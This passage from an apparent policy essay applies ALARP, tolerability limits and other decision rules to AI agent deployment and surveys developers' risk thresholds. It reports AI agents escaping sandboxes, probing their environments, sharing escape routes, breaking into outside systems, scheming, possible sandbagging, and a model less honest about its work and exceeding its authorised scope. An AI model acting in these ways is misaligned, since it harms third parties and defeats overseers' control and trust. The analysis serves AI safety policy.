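An ordinary cost-benefit test would justify spending about £9,300. Because the consequences are severe, HSE multiplies this by 10, about the highest factor it considers likely, so it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000. A company would have to justify using a smaller factor. The example doesn't discount future safety benefits. At 1.5 percent a year, the highest rate the checklist allows, the £9,300 would fall to about £7,700.

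### The test and the limit in the fictional case

If the chance of an attack is 0.1 percent, isolation prevents $9 million of expected loss and costs $50 million, or 5.6 times its benefit. The company must buy it if the ALARP test requires spending up to 10 times the benefit, but not if the limit is 2 or 3 times.

| Chance of attack without isolation | Cost of isolation divided by its benefit | Factors that require isolation | Times above the 1 in 100,000 limit without isolation | Times above it with isolation |
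|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.6 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.68% (the mean) | 0.8 | 2, 3 and 10 | 680 | 68 |
| 3% | 0.2 | 2, 3 and 10 | 3,000 | 300 |

The factor that applies at 0.1 percent depends on whether this is a high or a low risk to the public. For an attack that would kill 1,000, a factor of 10 is easier to defend than a factor of 2, because HSE says that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect the number of people who could die at once, and it used 10 for an explosion that would kill 20. The company could still argue for a factor of 2 on the grounds that the average person's risk is only 1 in 10 million a year.

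Where a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE accepts the design and asks how to make it as safe as is reasonably practicable. Without this limit, the test could seem to forbid deployment, because at the mean chance, not deploying gives up $500 million to avoid $68 million of expected loss, a ratio of 7.4, which is less than 10. If isolation is already in place, the test would not forbid deployment, because not deploying would cost a further $450 million to avoid only $6.8 million of expected loss, a ratio of about 66.

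The tolerability limit can stop the business altogether. Even if the chance of a severe failure is only 0.1 percent without isolation, that is 100 times the illustrative limit. Isolation would reduce it to 10 times the limit. A second control that was equally effective and failed independently would bring it down to the limit of 1 in 100,000. At the mean chance, the company would still be at almost seven times the limit with both controls.

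This makes the extended limit far stricter than the other rules that use probabilities. Minimising expected cost never recommends against deployment in the company's range, and CVaR does so only above 0.45 percent. The limit does not count the $500 million in benefits, so anyone who thinks it should has to argue that the case is exceptional or that the limit is wrong for this kind of risk.

### An AI model that inspects welds

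In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) apply ALARP to an AI model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Three of the five authors are affiliated with HSE. Missed defects can cause leaks or ruptures in pipelines and pressure vessels, but a human inspector may need several minutes for each image.

In a test on 246 images of sound and defective welds, the model classed 2 of the 64 cracked welds and 7 of the 45 porous ones (those with small cavities) as sound. It found all 60 welds in which the weld metal hadn't fully penetrated the joint.

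The operator in the example has three options. A human inspector can examine every image at £350 per image, or the model can do the whole job alone. In the hybrid option, the model examines every image and the inspector checks those it classes as cracked or lacking penetration. The expected cost includes inspection, repairs and failures of unrepaired defective welds. Di Francesco and colleagues assume that the inspector never makes a mistake. For the most serious defect, they also assume that about three-quarters of failures cost around £50,000 and the rest average £240,000.

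| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lacking penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The inspector is cheapest for every kind of defective weld, because the hybrid misses a defect when the model classes the weld as sound. But the hybrid saves £306 on each sound weld. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid costs an average of £1,666 more than the inspector on each defective weld, so it is the better choice only if more than about 84.5 percent of welds are sound.

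The row for welds that lack penetration depends on how the analysis treats a test record with no errors. Di Francesco and colleagues first treat all the model's possible answers as equally likely, then update on the test results. After 60 correct answers out of 60, this leaves a 1 in 64 chance that the model will class the next such weld as sound. The model's cost is £1,500 more than the £3,000 repair, nearly all of it because of that chance.

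They also calculate that further testing of the model is worth at most £5,107 for a project with 100 images of welds that lack penetration. They consider the risk ALARP once further testing would cost more than its benefit. This test applies the expected-cost rule with a disproportion factor of 1. Under *Edwards*, the operator could refuse further testing only if it cost grossly more than its benefit.

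The study is a good template for decisions about AI systems that make frequent, fairly minor mistakes. It compares the AI with what people already do and shows that the best option can depend on how often the AI encounters each situation. Its method is less useful for the fictional company, because 246 images can reveal a mistake that happens a few percent of the time but not an attack that happens once in a billion runs.

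### A low estimate means a small budget

In the explosion example, the budget for all 25 years is only £93,000, although 20 people could die. It is so low because the calculation multiplies the loss by 1 in 4,000, the approximate chance of an explosion over the life of the plant, and the factor of 10 offsets only a small part of that reduction.

The result can conflict with HSE's intuitions. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says it is obviously proportionate to spend £1 million to prevent a major explosion that could kill 150 people. But with the checklist's yearly probability of an explosion and 25-year plant life, preventing the deaths would be worth only about £50,000. Even a disproportion factor of 10 would justify spending only about £500,000. Whether HSE is right depends on the probability of the explosion, which the example doesn't give.

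If the fictional company estimated the chance of an attack at 1 in a million, isolation would be worth $9,000, and with a factor of 10 the company would have to spend at most $90,000 on it. The same estimate would put the company below the 1 in 100,000 limit. A single optimistic estimate can therefore make both the ALARP test and the limit ineffective.

HSE mainly relies on sensitivity analysis, in which the company varies its assumptions to see whether the answer changes. HSE says that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has already used the extreme value of such an input, a cost-to-benefit ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than this uncertainty is not a compelling reason to refuse a control. For example, with a disproportion factor of 10 and a threefold uncertainty, the cost would have to be more than 30 times the benefit to give the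 company a compelling reason to refuse.

In the fictional case, the chance could be 30 times its most likely value of 0.1 percent. The company couldn't refuse isolation by citing a factor of 2 at 0.1 percent, because the ratio of 5.6 is only 2.8 times that factor, well within the 30-fold uncertainty. In effect, it has to decide by the top of its range, as it would if it minimised its worst expected cost. The analysis is then only as good as the evidence for the top of the range, and an analyst who is sure the chance is 1 in a million can still choose a narrow range around that figure.

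When a likelihood is extremely uncertain, HSE recommends assuming that the event will happen and considering only its consequences. This prevents a company from using a tiny probability estimate to dismiss a danger, but it overcorrects. If an attack were certain, isolation would prevent $9 billion of expected loss, and a factor of 10 would require the company to pay up to $90 billion for it. The approach works better for deciding whether a danger needs attention than how much to spend on it.

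### One limit, many systems

If 1,000 companies each had a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing the attack, and their agents failed independently, the chance of at least one attack would be about 1 percent a year. Every company would meet the limit, but the public would face about 1,000 times the risk the limit allows for one site.

Safety engineers already divide limits in a similar way within a site. Stanley and colleagues explain that a limit on societal risk covers every accident a site could cause, and that the industry commonly allows each type of accident a tenth of the total. They call this a generic rule of thumb, based on the idea that a site may have about ten accidents of similar scale. Dividing the limit among 1,000 companies would leave each with 1 in 100 million.

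Nobody is responsible for the total risk. HSE expects a company to consider the risk from its whole system rather than from one location at a time, but only the risks it can control. It treats a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods, as a single activity. A regulator could similarly treat all deployments of one AI model as a single activity and hold the developer to one limit.

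That would also help with shared failures, which a division into equal shares doesn't account for. If all 1,000 companies used the same model and their agents attacked together, they might kill a million people. The line on the FN curve would allow such an attack only once in 100 million years, but applying a judgement about Canvey Island to a million deaths goes well beyond the evidence.

### Can a company show that it meets the limit?

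A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, spread over a million runs, is 1 in 100 billion per run. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 billion runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that it met the limit. At ten cents a run, that would cost $30 billion. Testing therefore can't show that the company meets the limit, and a stepwise model would leave too much room for disagreement to settle whether it does.

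Companies have trouble with such limits even in established industries. Stanley and colleagues describe how sites with similar hazards sometimes have targets that differ by orders of magnitude for no clear reason. One common mistake is to compare the risk from an accident that could kill several people with a limit meant for one person's total risk. A company could make the same mistake with AI agents by reporting only that the average person's risk was below one in a million.

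The limit is still useful without a precise estimate. Whether the fictional company's chance is 0.1 or 3 percent, it is above 1 in 100,000. A regulator could reasonably put the burden of proof on a company whose estimate was far below what its evidence could support, since *Edwards* already puts the burden on the company in the ALARP test.

### When good practice is still forming

Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with relevant good practice, the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, and rarely do this arithmetic. A company can't use cost-benefit analysis to avoid good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. This usually protects people from a badly chosen probability, because the precaution is compulsory whatever the estimate.

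Good practice for AI agents is still forming, so it offers weak protection where the estimates are worst. HSE advises companies with a new technology to follow existing good practice as far as it goes and then ask what more they can do. It presumes they will take any further measures they find, unless a comparison of risk and sacrifice rules them out. A company that didn't isolate its agents would have to explain why, even if no standard mentioned isolation.

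A company couldn't justify omitting a precaution by saying that its competitors omit it too, because HSE warns that a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice. But a precaution doesn't become compulsory just because a few careful companies have adopted it. Someone has to evaluate it first, and for a fast-moving technology that evaluation may be out of date by the time it appears.

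HSE can also judge a risk intolerable without a numerical limit. It considers a ban if it can't find a reasonable control that people could trust to work in practice, or if the available controls don't allay society's concerns about the risk. Such bans are rare. In 1967, Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because people's exposure to it was so hard to control.

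For AI agents, this may be a more practical test than 1 in 100,000. A regulator would ask whether engineers had good reason to trust the isolation, which they can investigate by trying to break it. The regulator could then require changes to the agents instead of banning them or allowing them as they are. For example, Britain dealt with lead poisoning in the pottery industry by prohibiting glazes that release too much lead, and potters continued working with safer ones.

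## What risk limits have been proposed or adopted for AI?

Most limits that AI developers have adopted are based on what a model can do. A developer names a dangerous ability and promises safeguards once a model has it, usually without saying what chance of disaster would be too high. One numerical proposal, a ceiling of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, is thousands of times looser than the limits on aircraft.

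### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. The fictional company, for example, might require the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people to stay below 0.5 percent a year. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards. For example, any agent that can break into a hospital's clinical systems might have to run in isolation.

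Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies need both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are better in principle because they limit the harm itself, and a company that has set a numerical limit in advance will find it harder to talk itself into accepting more risk. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on, and a strict numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

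Suppose the fictional company starts from the 0.5 percent limit. Agents that can't break into hospital systems are below it, whatever they are inclined to do. Agents that can break in may have up to a 3 percent chance of attacking, but isolation would lower that to at most 0.3 percent. The company can therefore require isolation for every agent that can break in, and then it only has to test for that ability.

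Testing whether an agent can carry out an attack is much easier than measuring the chance that it will attack unprompted. Testers tell the agent to break into a copy of a hospital network and see whether it succeeds. A capable agent might succeed in 30 of 100 attempts, so 100 runs would reveal the ability. Showing that agents attack unprompted less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs.

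A capability threshold has its own weaknesses. It treats an agent that would almost never attack the same as one that often would, and a model might deliberately do badly on the capability test. Raman and colleagues point out that companies also build judgements about acceptable risk into their thresholds without stating them. They add that a focus on dramatic abilities can miss harms that accumulate through ordinary use, such as large-scale discrimination.

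Among the five rules, a risk threshold is a tolerability limit. A capability threshold is more like a precautionary rule, because a dangerous ability triggers protection even if nobody has shown that harm is likely.

### Limits in law and company policy

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless they reduced those risks. The companies could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Twelve developers had published such policies by the end of 2025, and governments have begun to build on them.

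The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a poor measure of risk but a useful first filter, because regulators can measure it early. The Act also requires developers to take measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, under which they must submit a risk-management framework to the EU's AI Office. A December 2024 draft of the Code asked each developer to describe when it would stop because its safeguards couldn't keep risk below an unacceptable level, which resembles a tolerability limit with the level set by the developer.

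California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. If the fictional company promised isolation and then skipped it, it could save $50 million and pay $1 million. If it promised only to consider isolation, it might pay nothing, so the law gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks below acceptable levels. This was a tolerability limit without a number. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, instead commits the company to publishing reports on whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. This is closer to minimising expected cost, since a large enough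 benefit can justify a risk that a fixed limit would rule out.

Anthropic also recommends stricter rules for the whole industry. For example, if AI systems have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage that later leads to a global catastrophe, the developer should make a strong argument that the systems won't do so. Like a strong precautionary rule, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

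The other large developers' policies also mix several rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of all twelve developers. In the version assessed, OpenAI sorted dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. It described safeguards for models at the High level, which resembles a precautionary rule, and promised to halt further development at the Critical level, which is more like a tolerability limit.

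Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" and listed safeguards it might use for models that reached them. This resembles a weak precautionary rule, which permits protection without specifying how much. The company also set levels for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as in the fictional attack. It called these levels exploratory and set no criteria for acceptable misalignment risk.

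Developers also disagree about how large a harm has to be before it counts.

| Developer | Harm of most concern | Would the fictional attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Yes, if a person directed the agents; xAI set no limit for loss of control |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only if it also gravely injured many survivors or caused far more economic damage |
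| Anthropic (2026) | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or destabilised global systems | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which the company did not define | Unclear |

### How developers scored on risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues scored each policy from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere's policy to 34 percent for Anthropic's 2025 policy, with a median of 18 percent. A developer that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

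The scores for risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, were among the lowest. Meta scored 22 percent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, while the other nine scored below 10. Meta did best partly because it named specific outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

No developer stated both a severity and a probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm but didn't say whether it would accept a 1 in 100 chance of it or only 1 in a million. No developer described how it had chosen its limit, either. A regulator therefore couldn't use these policies to work out whether the fictional company should isolate its agents at 0.1 percent, at 3 percent or at both.

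The scores measure how clearly a company states its limits, so a company that openly accepted a 10 percent chance of killing a million people could score better on risk tolerance than one that kept its risk very low but published nothing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments exist, not whether they are good, and that their standard is deliberately aspirational. They also disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, helped G42, which came third, with its policy.

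### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. Companies often measure it against their competitors' models. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's 2025 policy let it lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them. Meta counted a threat only if its model would "uniquely enable" it.

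This reasoning can be correct for misuse, because refusing to help terrorists prevents little harm if they can already get the same help from another company's model. It is much weaker for accidents. A competitor's decision to run its agents without isolation doesn't make the fictional company's agents any less likely to attack a hospital, and isolating the fictional company's agents prevents just as many attacks.

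Even for misuse, two companies that each reason correctly can leave the public worse off. Suppose terrorists would use whichever of two models lacked safeguards. Safeguards on both would cost each company $30 million and lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Together the companies would spend $60 million to prevent $90 million of expected loss. But if either company has no safeguards, the other would spend $30 million and prevent nothing, so each can justify having none by pointing to the other.

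Anthropic says it abandoned the earlier promise because of this sort of collective action problem. It argues if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. As a partial remedy, it has made some commitments that depend on competitors doing the same. A regulator can solve the problem more directly by requiring safeguards from both companies.

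Companies can also compare each model with their own previous one. Suppose the fictional company releases new agents every three months and approves any release that raises the yearly chance of an attack by no more than a fifth. Starting from 0.1 percent, the chance after ten releases is

0.1% × 1.2^10 ≈ 0.62%.

After twenty releases, the chance is about 3.8 percent. The company has now passed the break-even probability for isolation, although no single release looked like a large increase.

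A fixed baseline avoids this drift. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing models with "appropriate base cases" to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. Anthropic's current threshold for help with novel biological weapons uses a fixed baseline. The company asks whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later models don't change the baseline.

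### A ceiling of 1 percent a month

*How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for American regulation, includes a numerical limit on existential risk, here meaning the risk that AI irreversibly takes control from humanity and possibly kills everyone. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate this risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would then cap the weighted average of their estimates, for example at 1 percent per company per month.

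The Project bases the example on its guesses about the period between AI fully automating coding and AI outperforming the best human experts at almost every mental task. It guesses that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. Capping risk might let the United States lower that chance to about 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. Spread evenly over 18 months and three companies, 40 percent comes to slightly less than 1 percent per company per month. If the slower pace stretched the period to 30 months, the same total would allow each company only about 0.6 percent per month.

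A monthly risk of 1 percent compounds over a year to

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%.

If three companies each operated at the ceiling and their risks were independent, their combined risk would be about 30 percent a year. The planner in Jones's model would accept slightly less, 29 percent in total, even for AI that doubled life expectancy.

The AI Futures Project calls the ceiling enormously high and compares it with an American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A risk of 1 percent per month, spread over 730 hours, is about 14,000 times that rate, and an air crash very rarely kills more than several hundred people. If an AI takeover killed everyone, one company at the ceiling would expose each person to a yearly risk of death more than 1,000 times HSE's limit for members of the public.

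The ceiling is so loose because the Project bases it on what the United States could achieve alone, not on how much risk people should have to tolerate. The Project would tighten it if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. This applies marginal-risk reasoning to countries and has the same weakness, because each country can use the other's conduct to justify a looser limit.

A risk ceiling gives companies better incentives than a simple slowdown does. A company could stay below the ceiling by choosing a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model that showed signs of misalignment, and could advance faster when it had good evidence of safety. But a ceiling depends on its assessors. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. The Project also notes that an existing outside risk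 report, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, contains no numerical estimates. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a company was below 1 percent, and no one could tell from their past forecasts which of them was right.

### Joining a ceiling to a deadline

A ceiling on risk may require a long delay, but a government worried about a rival may want to limit that delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can promise both the ceiling and the limit on delay. As in Gan's study of fixed compute shares, a developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research.

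Gan takes most of the important inputs from the AI Futures Project: the 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent risks, the three companies, and a lead that allows about a year of delay. No stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, so the whole period can last at most 30 months. The ceiling is about 1.6 percent per company per month, or 0.0492 for all three together. Gan chose this ceiling so that one way of enforcing it would use exactly the permitted delay.

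The difficulty is that the last model in the period is extremely dangerous without safety research. Its mere operation would carry a risk rate of 2.82 a month, at which a catastrophe within one month would be about 94 percent likely. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. Let h be the danger of the last model without safety research, c the ceiling, and m the fastest rate at which research can reduce danger. Let a be the true productivity of safety research, as a multiple of the value Gan fits to the Project's judgements. The minimum time is then

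T = ln(h/c)/(a × m).

At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the total exceeds 30 months and no policy can satisfy both promises. On the same figures, a ceiling of exactly 1 percent per company would raise the minimum productivity to about 0.64 times Gan's figure.

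Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The developer uses all its computing power for safety research in the first year, then follows the original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the developer uses the rest for safety. At 0.69 of the fitted productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the fitted scenario.

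Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months. But over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had, because Gan assumes that services grow so fast that most of the value comes later. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps growing under any rule. A real company with no customers for 30 months would need somebody else to pay for its computers.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would let the regulator make the promise with a smaller loss of services to customers. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, seven and a half months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services. If it couldn't rule out a productivity of half the fitted value, it couldn't make the promise. In effect, the regulator applies a worst-case rule to a range of productivities,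 so the result depends on the bottom of that range, just as the fictional company's choice depends on the top of its own range.

The ceiling alone does little to limit total risk. A developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would create a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The risk is only 8 percent under Gan's policy because the danger stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. A limit on total risk over the whole period would prevent a developer from staying at the ceiling throughout, though the regulator would still need to know how productive safety research is.

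If a regulator instead fixes the shares of computing power, it knows how long development will take but not how dangerous it will be. In Gan's scenario, one set of fixed shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research turned out to be useless, because the developer would spend longer operating each dangerous model.

None of these percentages is an estimate of the real danger. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk doesn't change how productive the policy needs safety research to be, provided the ceiling falls in proportion. The policy would face a more serious problem if lessons from early models didn't protect later ones. If half that knowledge were lost, safety research would need to be more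 productive than the fitted value.

### ALARP in AI safety cases

Some safety engineers would rather bring the ALARP test into AI through safety cases. In a safety case, a company argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI developers now refer to them in their policies. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that researchers who write safety cases for advanced AI use the name but too little of the method.

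If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the harm can seem infinite, so that no safety case could justify deploying it. Feakins and colleagues propose avoiding this problem with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which would let the company deploy the model once further precautions became grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

But the ALARP test can't solve this problem by itself. If extinction is an infinite loss, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, and no cost is ever disproportionate. Someone first has to put a finite value on extinction. If removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth $80 million, the earlier figure, a disproportion factor of 10 would require the company to spend up to $800 million to remove it. ALARP therefore makes a decision more sensitive to tiny, unsupported probabilities than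 the ordinary expected-cost rule does.

ALARP is more useful for known dangers that a company can reduce in stages. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that rely mainly on tests of the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it passed its test flights. An AI developer should likewise consider what it could change in the training data, in later training and after release, and record why it accepts the remaining risk.

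Feakins and colleagues give the example of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that a training method could reduce the rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Feakins and colleagues say the developer might accept what remains as residual risk. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), it could do so only after showing that further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth.

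## Do the rules favour safety training or hard technical controls?

Most of the rules favour isolation in the fictional case, because they give enough weight to the possibility that safety training has failed to carry over. More training is the better choice only for a company that is fairly confident its safety training has carried over. But the case assumes that isolation works equally well against a badly trained model, and several incidents in 2026 give reason to doubt that.

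### Adding a cheaper option

Suppose the company can also buy extra safety training for $5 million a year. It removes 95 percent of the remaining chance of an attack if training carries over to the situations the agents will meet, and otherwise has no effect.

| Option | Expected cost if training carries over | Expected cost if it does not | Expected cost at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Largest regret |
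|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training only | $10 million | $300 million | $68 million | $220 million |
| Extra safety training | $5.5 million | $305 million | $65.4 million | $225 million |
| Network isolation | $51 million | $80 million | $56.8 million | $45.5 million |
| Extra training and isolation | $55 million | $85 million | $61 million | $49.6 million |
| Do not deploy | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $494.5 million |

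If the company uses the most likely probability, 0.1 percent, extra training is the cheapest option. If it uses the weighted mean, isolation is cheapest. Isolation also has the lowest worst-case expected cost, $80 million, and the smallest maximum regret.

The rules differ in the weight, w, they give to the world in which training has failed. The expected cost in millions of dollars is 5.5 + 299.5w for extra training and 51 + 29w for isolation, so isolation is cheaper when w is above about 0.17. A company that considers only the most likely chance sets w to 0, while one that minimises expected cost uses its own weight of 0.2. If the choice is only between extra training and isolation, minimising the largest regret gives the same answer as setting w to 0.5, and minimising the worst expected cost gives the same answer as setting w to 1.

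Isolation is therefore only narrowly better on expected cost but much better under the worst-case rules. Risk aversion also strengthens the case for isolation. The $20 billion company that counts expected losses double would prefer isolation to extra training at any w above about 0.09.

Each safeguard also prevents less loss when the other is in place. Extra training prevents $7.6 million of expected loss if the company has no isolation, but only $0.76 million if it does, so a company with isolation shouldn't pay $5 million for it. Isolation prevents $61.2 million of expected loss without extra training and $54.4 million with it. Isolation keeps most of its value because extra training works only in the scenario where the danger was already small.

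This also affects the ALARP test. If the chance of an attack is 0.1 percent and the company has already bought extra training, isolation would cost about 111 times its benefit, so the company could refuse it even with a disproportion factor of 10. At the weighted mean, the company must buy isolation whatever the factor. The illustrative tolerability limit of 1 in 100,000 a year applies regardless of cost. If training carries over, buying both safeguards meets the limit by reducing the chance to 1 in 200,000. If training doesn't carry over, the chance with both is 300 times the limit.

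### How isolation failed in 2026

In four incidents during tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude models got into outside organisations' computer systems. Anthropic traced all four to test environments built by one outside partner. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the environment itself.

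These models reached the internet because of a human error unrelated to their training, and Anthropic believes working isolation would have prevented the incidents. This kind of failure fits the fictional case quite well. If engineers leave one deployment in ten open by mistake, isolation removes 90 percent of the chance of an attack, whether or not the safety training has carried over.

OpenAI's engineers had tested their isolation, but in July its agents found flaws that nobody knew about, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had increasingly probed the limits of their tools and surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced this behaviour,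 which may have made the model more likely to do the same in the tests. Agents that were supposed to work separately also shared what they found, so when one discovered a way out, others could use it.

Here the failures of training and isolation were correlated, because the same training that made the agents willing to break rules also gave them practice at looking for weaknesses. A company facing agents like these shouldn't assume that isolation will stop 90 percent of their attacks.

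Suppose isolation still stops 90 percent of attacks when training has carried over, but a smaller share when it hasn't. Under expected cost, isolation remains the best option only if that smaller share is at least 76 percent. The threshold falls to about 32 percent if the company minimises its largest regret, and to a sixth if it minimises its worst expected cost. The worst-case rules can therefore favour isolation even when it is much leakier, provided the company is sure of the minimum share of attacks it will stop.

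Engineers can investigate this share directly by attacking the isolation themselves. OpenAI did so after another incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to escape. Some escaped through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

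That is more reassuring than an untested sandbox, but it is still OpenAI's assessment of its own work. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. An isolation test also goes out of date when a more capable model arrives.

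### Does better training carry over?

In Anthropic's four incidents, isolation was missing and the company had switched off its usual filters against hacking, so training was almost the only safeguard left. Training didn't stop the models from starting their attacks. One internal research model stopped after realising that its target was real, but when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence against this. In reruns, it stopped only when the researchers made the evidence unmistakable.

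In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. That is a reduction of about 62.5 percent, compared with the 95 percent the fictional company hopes to get from extra training. With a 62.5 percent reduction, the extra training would only just pay for itself at the weighted mean. The comparison is rough because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that the test was a simulation.

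There is more direct evidence that the right training helps. When Anthropic added more alignment training, its models showed less of the biased reasoning seen in the incidents, on a test the researchers had kept out of training. This suggests the training generalised at least somewhat, though the test was still much more similar to the training than a year of work in hospitals would be.

Training can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested misbehaved as badly. The fictional case assumes that extra training has no effect if it fails to carry over. If it instead raised the chance of an attack from 3 to 4 percent, its expected cost at the weighted mean would be $85.4 million,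 and the company would do better to keep its ordinary training.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a recent example of a new model behaving worse than its predecessor. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at staying within its authorised scope. It would push ahead without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

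OpenAI gave up less with this decision than the fictional company would by not deploying at all, because OpenAI could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the withheld model wouldn't have been good for users, so the company had a commercial reason to hold it back.

The decision shows that tests can reveal bad behaviour before release. In the fictional case, the perfect test of whether training had carried over would now be worth up to $36.4 million, compared with up to $32.8 million earlier, because the company could buy extra training after a good result. A test that missed half of all failures but never raised a false alarm would be worth only $13.9 million.

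Real tests miss failures. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI then turned those failures into new tests and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use.

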